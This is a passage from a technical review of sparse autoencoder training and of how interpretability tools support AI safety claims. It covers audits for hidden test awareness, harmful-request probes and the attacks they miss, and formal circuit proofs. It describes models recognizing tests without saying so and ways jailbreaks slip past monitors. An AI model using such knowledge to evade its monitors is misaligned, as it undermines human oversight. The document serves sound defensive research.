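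Too high an L0 also produces mixed latents, but many latents are still correct. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to the correct value of 11 learned the right features, whereas one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones. Both finished with the same objective and the same kind of gradient, so the second had probably got stuck in a poor minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. In their toy models, the latents' directions overlap least at the correct L0, so measuring this overlap is a way to look for the correct L0 when the features are unknown.

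The objective can also favour feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a model represents a collie as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "dog" and one for "collie". A correct dictionary needs two active latents for a collie. If the collie latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the input by itself, and the "dog" latent then fires on every breed except collies. The reconstruction is equally good, but L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$.

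*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives absorption from the objective alone. The analysis uses an L1 penalty and gives each input its best possible code directly, without an encoder, threshold or surrogate gradient. It finds that an optimal feature never turns on only while another is active. This rules out a correct collie latent, which would turn on only while the dog latent is active. The analysis also explains feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones.

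Dorrell also finds that real SAEs satisfy these optimality conditions on their training data and increasingly violate them on more distant data. Ordinary training therefore seems to bring SAEs close enough to an optimum to show its structure. But the conditions are necessary, not sufficient, so an SAE could satisfy them and still be far from the best dictionary.

### Ties that the loss cannot break

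Sometimes a wrong dictionary scores as well on the objective as a right one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) studies features so rare that they almost never occur together. The reconstruction loss is then zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each feature correctly by itself. With more latents than features, many dictionaries can reach zero loss, and some of them contain none of the true features.

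For instance, let the features be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and give the SAE three latents with directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. With ReLU activations, the first two latents together reconstruct $(1, 0)$ exactly, and the first and third reconstruct $(0, 1)$. The reconstruction loss is zero, although every latent is at least 45 degrees away from both features. A sparsity penalty would rule out this dictionary because it uses two latents where one would do. The zero-loss theorem of Tang and colleagues covers only reconstruction error, so it overstates the range of dictionaries that a real SAE could learn.

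Ties can survive a sparsity penalty, though. With dictionary directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the codes $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, \sqrt{2})$ both reconstruct the input $(2, 1)$ perfectly with two active latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Even if every training run found the same dictionary, the codes could still differ.

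An SAE is identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data must produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Identifiability doesn't guarantee that the runs find the model's true features, but two runs with different results can't both have found them.

A classical condition that prevents such ties is the restricted isometry property. It requires the dictionary $D$ to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code $\mathbf{z}$:

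$$\left|\frac{\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{z}\|^2} - 1\right| \le \delta.$$

The two codes in the example differ by $(1, 1, -\sqrt{2})$. This vector has a squared length of 4, but the dictionary maps it to zero, which no $\delta$ below 1 allows. Checking every possible set of active latents is infeasible for a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for sets that the data produce. $D$ must preserve the length of any code that uses only latents active on at least one of two random inputs. If two SAEs meet this approximate condition, reconstruct well and activate sufficiently varied combinations of latents, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree. The theorem doesn't depend on how either SAE was trained.

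To make a TopK SAE more stable in practice, they allowed negative activation values using the AbsTopK function from Zhu, Khalili and Zhu's *AbsTopK* (2025), added a penalty that encourages the isometry condition, and replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. The table shows how much the active latents overlapped between runs after matching, where 1 means identical. DINOv2 is an image model.

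| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The score on synthetic data is nearly perfect partly because the features take both signs, which suits an SAE that allows negative values. On real activations, the full version was less stable than plain TopK. The isometry penalty helped on DINOv2 but reduced the overlap on Pythia.

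The synthetic results also suggest that the encoder is the problem. With negative values allowed, a standard sparse-coding algorithm applied to the learned dictionaries reached an overlap of 0.914, compared with 0.487 for the SAE's own encoders. The dictionaries were good, but the encoders, which use a single linear step followed by a selection, could not find the right codes.

### How much dictionaries change between runs

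In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent to a counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their latents, and those with 32,000 latents for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that another run would find.

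Dictionaries look more stable across runs when judged by average similarity. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Song and colleagues arguing that TopK dictionaries are stable under retraining. Their own Pythia dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs, but the overlap between active latents was only 0.40.

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK. That fits the gradient explanation, since backpropagation computes the complete gradient for a ReLU SAE but only part of it for TopK. But the ReLU and Gated SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, so the objective could also explain the difference. The comparison did not include JumpReLU, so it gives no direct evidence about the straight-through estimator.

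Some of the instability may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents which fail to reappear in other runs mostly fire rarely, respond to surface patterns in the text and have little individual effect on the model's predictions. In their synthetic data, where some features occupied several dimensions, different runs found the same subspace but divided it into different latents. If a concept fills a plane evenly, no pair of directions in that plane is more correct than another, so no gradient can identify a better pair.

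### A poor minimum with an exact gradient

Tang and colleagues also give an example in which the correct dictionary has the lowest loss but training can stop at a different one. The inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the SAE has two latents, but only the higher-scoring one can fire. The first latent has encoder weights $(1, 1)$ and decoder weights $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$. The second has all-zero weights and is dead.

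The first latent has a score of 1 on both inputs, so the SAE reconstructs both as $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$. Each reconstruction has a squared error of $\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$, so the total loss is 1. With one latent per feature, the loss would be 0.

The decoder's gradient is zero because $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$ is the average of the two inputs, the best single vector for reconstructing both. The encoder's gradient is also zero. On the first input, the remaining error is $(\frac{1}{2}, -\frac{1}{2})$, which is perpendicular to the decoder direction, so slightly changing the activation value does not change the loss to first order. The same holds on the second input. The dead latent is never selected, so it gets no gradient.

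These gradients are exact for a fixed pattern of active latents, and adding the missing boundary term would not help. The dead latent's score is 0 and the winner's is 1, so no small change to the weights alters which latent fires. While one latent represents both features, the loss cannot fall below 1. An unbiased gradient would therefore also be zero here. Random noise might still move the SAE out of this state, because the loss stays at 1 along a path on which the first latent gradually stops representing one of the features.

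Such points are common, according to another of their theorems. Whenever some encoder can divide the features among latents so that at least one latent serves several features, there is a point with positive loss where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone, without changing the division, does not reduce the loss. This condition is weaker in general than being a local minimum, since changing both together might reduce the loss.

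### Comparing SAEs with and without a surrogate gradient

If biased surrogate gradients were the main problem, JumpReLU SAEs should do worse than SAEs trained without them. Three synthetic benchmarks allow this comparison, but none includes Gated SAEs.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 100-dimensional data generated from 3,200 features, of which 20 were active on average. All the SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. In one version of the data every feature was equally common, and in another the frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and SAEs with 16,000 latents. They also used a stricter criterion for recovery, a similarity above 0.95.

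| SAE | Surrogate gradient | Korznikov, equal frequencies | Korznikov, unequal frequencies | Tang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | No | 99.9% | 43% | 84.9% |
| BatchTopK | No | 0.1% | 7–9% | 84.8% |
| JumpReLU | Yes | Almost none | 7–9% | 0% |
| ReLU | No | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

JumpReLU does badly in both studies, but BatchTopK does equally badly in Korznikov and colleagues' data, as does ReLU in Tang and colleagues'. Neither BatchTopK nor ReLU uses a surrogate gradient, so the straight-through estimator can't be the only cause of these failures. Tang and colleagues' figures may also reflect different levels of sparsity, especially for ReLU and JumpReLU, because neither fixes L0 directly.

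The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is more informative. Both ignore swaps in the selection, but TopK limits L0 for each example and BatchTopK only for the whole batch. When features were equally common, recovery was 99.9 per cent with TopK and almost zero with BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter constraint leaves less room for alternative solutions. The constraint clearly matters a great deal, but the result doesn't show whether a wrong dictionary has a lower loss under the batch constraint or the correct one is just harder to find. Comparing the losses of the correct and learned dictionaries under that constraint would settle this.

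Other comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues prove that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders correspond, respectively, to an L1 sparsity penalty, an L0 penalty and a hard limit on L0. Replacing JumpReLU with ReLU therefore changes the objective along with the gradient.

*SynthSAEBench* uses more realistic data, with 16,384 features that can be correlated or hierarchical, and SAEs with only 4,096 latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost equally good at detecting features when L0 was 20 or 25. JumpReLU's window was as wide as its starting threshold, so if the density was flat, the first-order bias in its threshold gradient began at around a quarter of $\theta^2$. Either that bias did little damage, or BatchTopK's shared cutoff and missing terms hurt detection about as much.

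The best detector in that benchmark was the Matryoshka SAE. It uses BatchTopK selection but sums the reconstruction losses from the first 128, first 512, first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents. Changing the objective while keeping the selection rule thus improved the features, although it worsened reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAEs also had their own auxiliary loss for dead latents. Their F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, peaked at about 0.88. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features more accurately.

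Tang and colleagues changed the objective in another way, adding a penalty that ties a few latents to known feature directions, and then measured recovery of the remaining features. BatchTopK's recovery rose from 84.8 to 89.4 per cent. JumpReLU still recovered none by the study's strict criterion, but its average best similarity rose from 0.24 to 0.33.

The encoder's shape also limits which concepts an SAE can capture. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU latents both fire on one side of a flat boundary. Both therefore failed on synthetic concepts that no flat boundary can separate from the rest, although only JumpReLU has a surrogate gradient. TopK had trouble with concepts that need different numbers of latents, because it uses the same number for every input.

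### What the gradient could still explain

None of this rules out the gradient as a cause. Absorption and a low L0 explain merged latents well, but they explain missing features less convincingly. In Korznikov and colleagues' data with unequal feature frequencies, the dictionary had room for every feature, yet all four kinds of SAE found mostly common ones. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest latents were the least likely to reappear in another run. JumpReLU's thresholds get the fewest borderline examples for rare latents, and the encoder's missing boundary term would be hardest to estimate for them.

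The objective also makes rare features hard to learn. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 inputs contributes very little to the average loss, so training would pick it up slowly even with an exact gradient. *SynthSAEBench* has four times as many features as latents, so the dictionary with the lowest loss may leave out most rare features. One could separate the effects of the objective and the gradient by showing rare features more often during training and giving those examples proportionally less weight. This would make the gradient for rare latents less noisy without changing the objective.

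Dead latents are stronger evidence that training falls short. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and, after 5,000 steps, began resetting dead latents towards poorly reconstructed directions. The final loss was lower than without resets, so the standard run had missed a better solution to the same problem. A boundary term would have helped only those of its dead latents that narrowly missed firing, because the true gradient is also zero for a latent that never comes close to firing.

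Nelson and colleagues' results with a five-step encoder also suggest that the problem lies in training. On Pythia, this encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of their four SAEs but the least stable codes, and they conclude that the remaining obstacle is probably optimization. The encoder makes a hard selection at each step, so ordinary backpropagation may omit a boundary term each time. They did not test this explanation.

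Changing the training method can make a large difference. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by its effect on the model's outputs rather than on its weights. After 1,000 updates, its SAE matched the true features better than versions trained with ordinary gradient steps did after 100,000, and it also detected rare features better. But the full recipe also changes how the SAE computes its codes, so the improvement may not come from the gradient alone.

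The two causes can also combine. A JumpReLU SAE's L0 depends on its thresholds, so a biased threshold gradient can make L0 too low, and the reconstruction loss then favors latents that mix features. In Baker and Li's noisiest SAEs, L0 fell far below its target. They did not check for mixed latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results are a reason to look for them. Someone who inspected only the finished dictionary would attribute the mixing to the objective, even though the biased gradient had caused the low L0 that led to it.

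*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its training method recovers the true features under certain conditions, but notes that the theory does not apply to JumpReLU because JumpReLU is not smooth enough.

### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a test of the estimator alone comes from image modelling. *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (2022) trained a sparse model whose latents are exactly zero below a threshold. With the ordinary derivative, latents below the threshold get no gradient from the reconstruction error but still get one from another term of the loss. Training became numerically unstable, and when the researchers drew more samples to prevent this, the latents collapsed to zero in all three runs. A straight-through estimator avoided the problem. The choice of estimator can determine whether training works at all, and in this case the biased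 one was better. However, the test measured whether the latents collapsed, not whether they matched true features.

None of the SAE studies discussed here changes only the estimator and then measures how many known features the SAE recovers. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. It would train JumpReLU SAEs on synthetic data with a fixed price per active latent, using the same starting weights and data order for three versions of the gradient:

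- the usual window, applied only to the thresholds;
- the same window, applied to the encoder as well, which supplies the missing boundary term;
- a reference gradient for both, with a window ten times narrower and a hundred times more examples.

According to the formulas for JumpReLU thresholds, the reference would cut both the first-order bias and the variance of the threshold gradient to about a tenth. The extra examples should be used only for the boundary terms, because otherwise they would also improve the ordinary gradient. Each version would need several random seeds and its own learning rate, chosen with the same number of trials.

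The experiment should use as many latents as there are features, so that the correct dictionary is a possible solution. Freezing the decoder at the true directions and training the rest with the reference gradient would give that dictionary's loss. The results would distinguish three cases.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The trained dictionaries have a lower loss than the correct one | Objective |
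| The correct dictionary has a lower loss, and the reference gradient recovers more features than the usual one | Biased or noisy gradient |
| The correct dictionary has a lower loss, but all three gradients stop short of it | Poor local minima or too few training steps |

Experiments should report recovery separately for common and rare features, since the cause of poor recovery may differ between them. With the same penalty, a biased gradient may also change L0, which is part of its effect. A second set of runs with penalties adjusted to give equal L0 would show how much of the damage remains without that change.

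Real activations could not replace the synthetic data, because the usual scores barely depend on the dictionary's directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. With BatchTopK, these SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. On targeted edits to the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal training. A better gradient could therefore recover many more true features without noticeably improving these scores.

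Compute is not much of an obstacle. *SynthSAEBench* trains a standard SAE on 200 million samples in 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. At that size, training five seeds of each of the two less compute-intensive versions would take less than four hours. Only the reference gradient would need a lot of compute.

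## Which safety guarantees depend on the training gradient

A biased gradient matters for safety only if someone relies on a claim that the bias could make false. Developers use interpretability tools to audit new models before release, to detect harmful requests or deception, and to make localized edits, such as removing a dangerous ability. Each use relies on several claims, some of which depend on the tool's training much more than others.

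### Audits before release

In February 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In its safety assessment, the company experimented with SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. It also used natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that translates activations into plain English. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these translations revealed cases where the model had recognized a test without saying so. Like SAEs, these autoencoders have a discrete bottleneck, because they encode activations as text and each word is chosen from a fixed vocabulary.

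Two months later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises the audit's methods, researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They then used gradients to pick out the latents that influenced a behaviour. Some had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". The audit also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that the researchers suppressed the relevant internal representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

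As with finished masks, such an intervention is valid no matter which gradient trained the SAE. But researchers can only suppress what they have found, and they will miss a representation that has no latent. The gradient-based ranking can also place an important latent so low that researchers never examine it, because gradients predict the effects of large changes poorly.

### Positive and negative claims

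A positive claim is about something researchers have already found, such as a detector that catches certain attacks or a circuit that is enough to perform a task. They can test the claim on the finished tool, whichever gradient they used in training. A poor gradient may produce a poor detector, but testing will show how well it works.

Researchers make a negative claim when they say that a model has no feature for deception, or that nothing beyond what they found contributes to a behaviour. Such a claim is only as reliable as the search behind it, so any weakness in the gradient estimator or the objective also weakens the claim.

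Suppose investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a certain dangerous feature, and they train a dictionary and find no latent for it. If the dictionary would recover an existing feature only 9 per cent of the time, this result lowers the probability only from 50 to 48 per cent. With a recovery rate of 99 per cent, the probability would fall to 1 per cent. On Korznikov and colleagues' data with unequal feature frequencies, most SAE types achieved a recovery rate of about 9 per cent at best.

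Those SAEs still explained around 71 per cent of the variance in the data, so a reconstruction score is a poor way to detect missing features. Dangerous features may also be rare, and the thresholds of rare latents get the least training. Training a second dictionary could help, since Nelson and colleagues expect separate runs to find different features, but both runs can still miss the same one. A better gradient would make the negative claim more credible only to the extent that the old gradient caused the misses.

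Some negative claims don't depend on a search. Researchers can test whether anything outside a circuit matters on given inputs by replacing all the components outside it and checking whether the output changes. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models make this especially easy. Four central components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so a researcher could examine the other 32 one by one. This approach doesn't work for features that a dictionary failed to learn, because nobody can list them.

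Localized edits usually involve both kinds of claim. A team can test whether switching off a latent stops a model from explaining how to carry out a particular attack. The stronger claim, that no prompt can make the model explain the attack, is negative. The same knowledge may also be stored in a direction missing from the dictionary, and a different prompt could elicit it.

### Detectors for harmful requests

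In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent. They used Gemma 2 9B and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, whose thresholds were trained with the straight-through estimator. Their probes had to recognize harmful requests even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) disguised them. The probes also had to ignore harmless prompts that quoted harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. A separate set of 3,850 prompts from other sources included jailbreaks and harmless variations that were not in the training data.

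An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the separate set. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with around 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the separate set. The team had expected them to do better there, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

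The team then trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. Using the original dictionaries' reconstructions lowered performance by only 0.002 on test prompts similar to the training data but by 0.048 on the separate set. The SAEs had therefore lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Someone who searched these dictionaries for a good harmful-intent latent would have found none, and might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't represent harmful intent. The linear probe shows that the activations contain the information. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case an SAE could work properly and still have no single latent for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gradient, the objective or the concept itself was responsible for the missing latent.

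SAEs did help the team find a fault in their data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Anyone can confirm such a finding by looking at the prompts, so it doesn't matter how the SAE was trained.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods gave results similar to those of SAEs, including for finding accidental patterns in data. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Partly because of such results, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. More recently, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a linear direction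 for harmful intent in all 12 models it examined, and 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit it.

Linear probes need no surrogate gradient, so the best-supported detectors for this use avoid the problem entirely.

### Whether a test carries over to new inputs

A positive check covers only the kinds of input tested. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful prompts were more than 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes kept about the same AUC when moved from a base model to two models derived from it. But a decision threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and in an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones that sounded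 harmful.

Google DeepMind ran into the same problem while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe, a prompted language model and a new probe that scores short windows of text and reports the highest score. The table shows the percentage of attacks each method missed.

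| Attacks | Linear probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| New disguises written by an AI | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, and testing it only on short requests would not have revealed this. It averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the average. The probe was trained with the correct gradient, so a better estimator would not have helped.

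The new probe makes a hard choice between windows by taking the maximum score, but it needs no surrogate gradient. When two windows tie, both give the same score, so the output has a kink there but no jump.

Adding a hard choice after training can still cause errors. A probe that averaged over tokens with soft weights gave no false alarms on ordinary long prompts, but replacing the average with a hard maximum made it flag 44 per cent of them. A version trained with the hard maximum flagged 8 per cent, but a larger version trained the same way flagged 82 per cent. Testing the finished probes made these failures easy to see.

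When a test leaves out some inputs, users can also run a new one. A company that starts to receive longer prompts can measure the detector's errors on them without knowing anything about its training. The company can also add a second check. Kramár and colleagues sent the 8 per cent of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combined error was lower than that of either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. It did not solve the problem of adaptive attackers, who can look for the inputs that a test left out.

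### What a clean test result guarantees

Suppose a detector catches all of 3,000 harmful prompts, drawn independently from some source. If its true miss rate on that source is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. This bound comes from the rule of three, an approximation that divides 3 by the number of cases. The calculation does not depend on how the detector was designed or trained.

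The bound assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings each of 30 basic attacks, and the detector catches either all or none of the rewordings of an attack, there are only 30 independent cases and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

The bound also assumes that the team didn't use the test prompts to choose the detector. If the team tried 20 detectors on those prompts and kept one with no misses, a simple correction raises the bound to 0.2 per cent. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and avoided this problem by using separate validation data to choose among the results.

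Finally, the bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. If 1 per cent of real attacks are of a new type that the detector always misses, the overall miss rate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the bound. An average over past prompts is weak evidence of how the detector will perform against an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

Even a valid bound may be too weak for heavy use. If a test produces no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, or up to 10,000 false alarms on ten million prompts. Guaranteeing a rate no higher than 0.001 per cent would take about 300,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

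The misses and false alarms also have to be measured at the same threshold, since any detector can avoid misses by flagging everything. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* describes a deployed classifier with an AUC of 0.94 that caught only 30 per cent of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

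### Compact proofs

A formal proof can cover every possible input. The simplest such proof runs the model on all of them, which is feasible only for tiny models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used explanations of how a model works to shorten the proof.

The experiments used 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. The models had a single attention head and no feedforward layers, and were 99.92 per cent accurate on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to.

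Each proof is a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. One proof shows that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace parts of the model with simple approximations. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst possible value.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
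|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 70.2% | 2 million |
| A shorter proof with cruder approximations | 31.6% | 2 million |

A wrong explanation can lower the accuracy that a compact proof guarantees, but it can't make the proof invalid. Any guarantee would therefore still hold if researchers started from a circuit that they found with a badly biased gradient. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations from any other method. The proofs also subtract the most accuracy that the unexplained parts could remove, so they don't have to assume that those parts don't matter.

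This caution also makes larger models difficult to verify. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. In deep networks, such errors can build up in many more places.

A proof also needs a formal definition of success. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not deceive the user".

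### Circuits that match the model over a whole region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural network verification, which calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a region. Here, the region contains every slightly altered version of a few chosen images. The software runs a model and a proposed circuit side by side and proves that their outputs stay close throughout the region.

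The paper compares certified circuits with circuits known to match the model only on the chosen images. The third column shows how often the uncertified circuits also match the model throughout the surrounding region. Certified circuits always match it there, and they contain only slightly more components.

| Task | Model size | Uncertified circuits that matched throughout | Average time to find a certified circuit |
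|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Finding an uncertified circuit took less than a second. The high failure rates suggest that agreement on a few examples is weak evidence of agreement on other inputs, even ones that look almost identical.

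A second kind of certificate proves that the circuit still matches the model on the chosen images when components outside the circuit take any values they could have for inputs in the region. Only 33 to 63 per cent of circuits that passed the usual test with mean ablation met this stricter standard. The certificate proves a negative claim, that the rest of the network doesn't matter, without relying on a successful search. The proof took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

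The certificates are weaker than "matches the model" suggests. For digits and photographs, the circuit's score for the correct class may differ from the model's by up to 2 logits, which can be enough to change the answer. Each certificate also covers only the neighbourhoods of three images. Exact verification becomes much harder as networks grow, and current verifiers cannot handle modern language models.

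### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) covers larger models, including GPT-2 Small and the image classifier ResNet-101, by proving a different guarantee. It proves that the certified decisions about which components belong in a circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a few of the examples used to find the circuit.

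The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs a circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in or out only if it can be confident that the algorithm would make the same decision in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs. Components with less consistent results are left out of the circuit. The certified decisions then hold for up to $r$ changes to the examples, where

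$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

The standard settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, give $r = 1$ with 99.9 per cent confidence. To allow five changes with the same $\tau$, the method would have to delete about 89 per cent of the examples each time, so it would have to start with a large set.

On the names task in GPT-2 Small, certified circuits kept 100 per cent accuracy with 58 per cent fewer connections than the underlying algorithm's circuits. Certification involved running that algorithm 1,000 times, but it took only about 2.4 times as long as a single run because the runs shared most of their calculations.

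The image results are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time. But the team tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100 per cent on crocodiles. A circuit so much more accurate than the model is probably not doing what the model does.

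For a tool with a biased gradient, the bigger limitation is that a stable result can still be wrong. If a surrogate gradient leads training to drop an important component in every run, the method will certify that component's exclusion. It removes decisions that vary with the examples, but not consistent errors. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete ones.

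The tests covered algorithms that score components directly, not learned masks. In principle the method works with any algorithm, but learned masks would require training a new mask for each set of examples, and those runs could not share calculations in the same way. The computation required could then be closer to 1,000 training runs than to 2.4.
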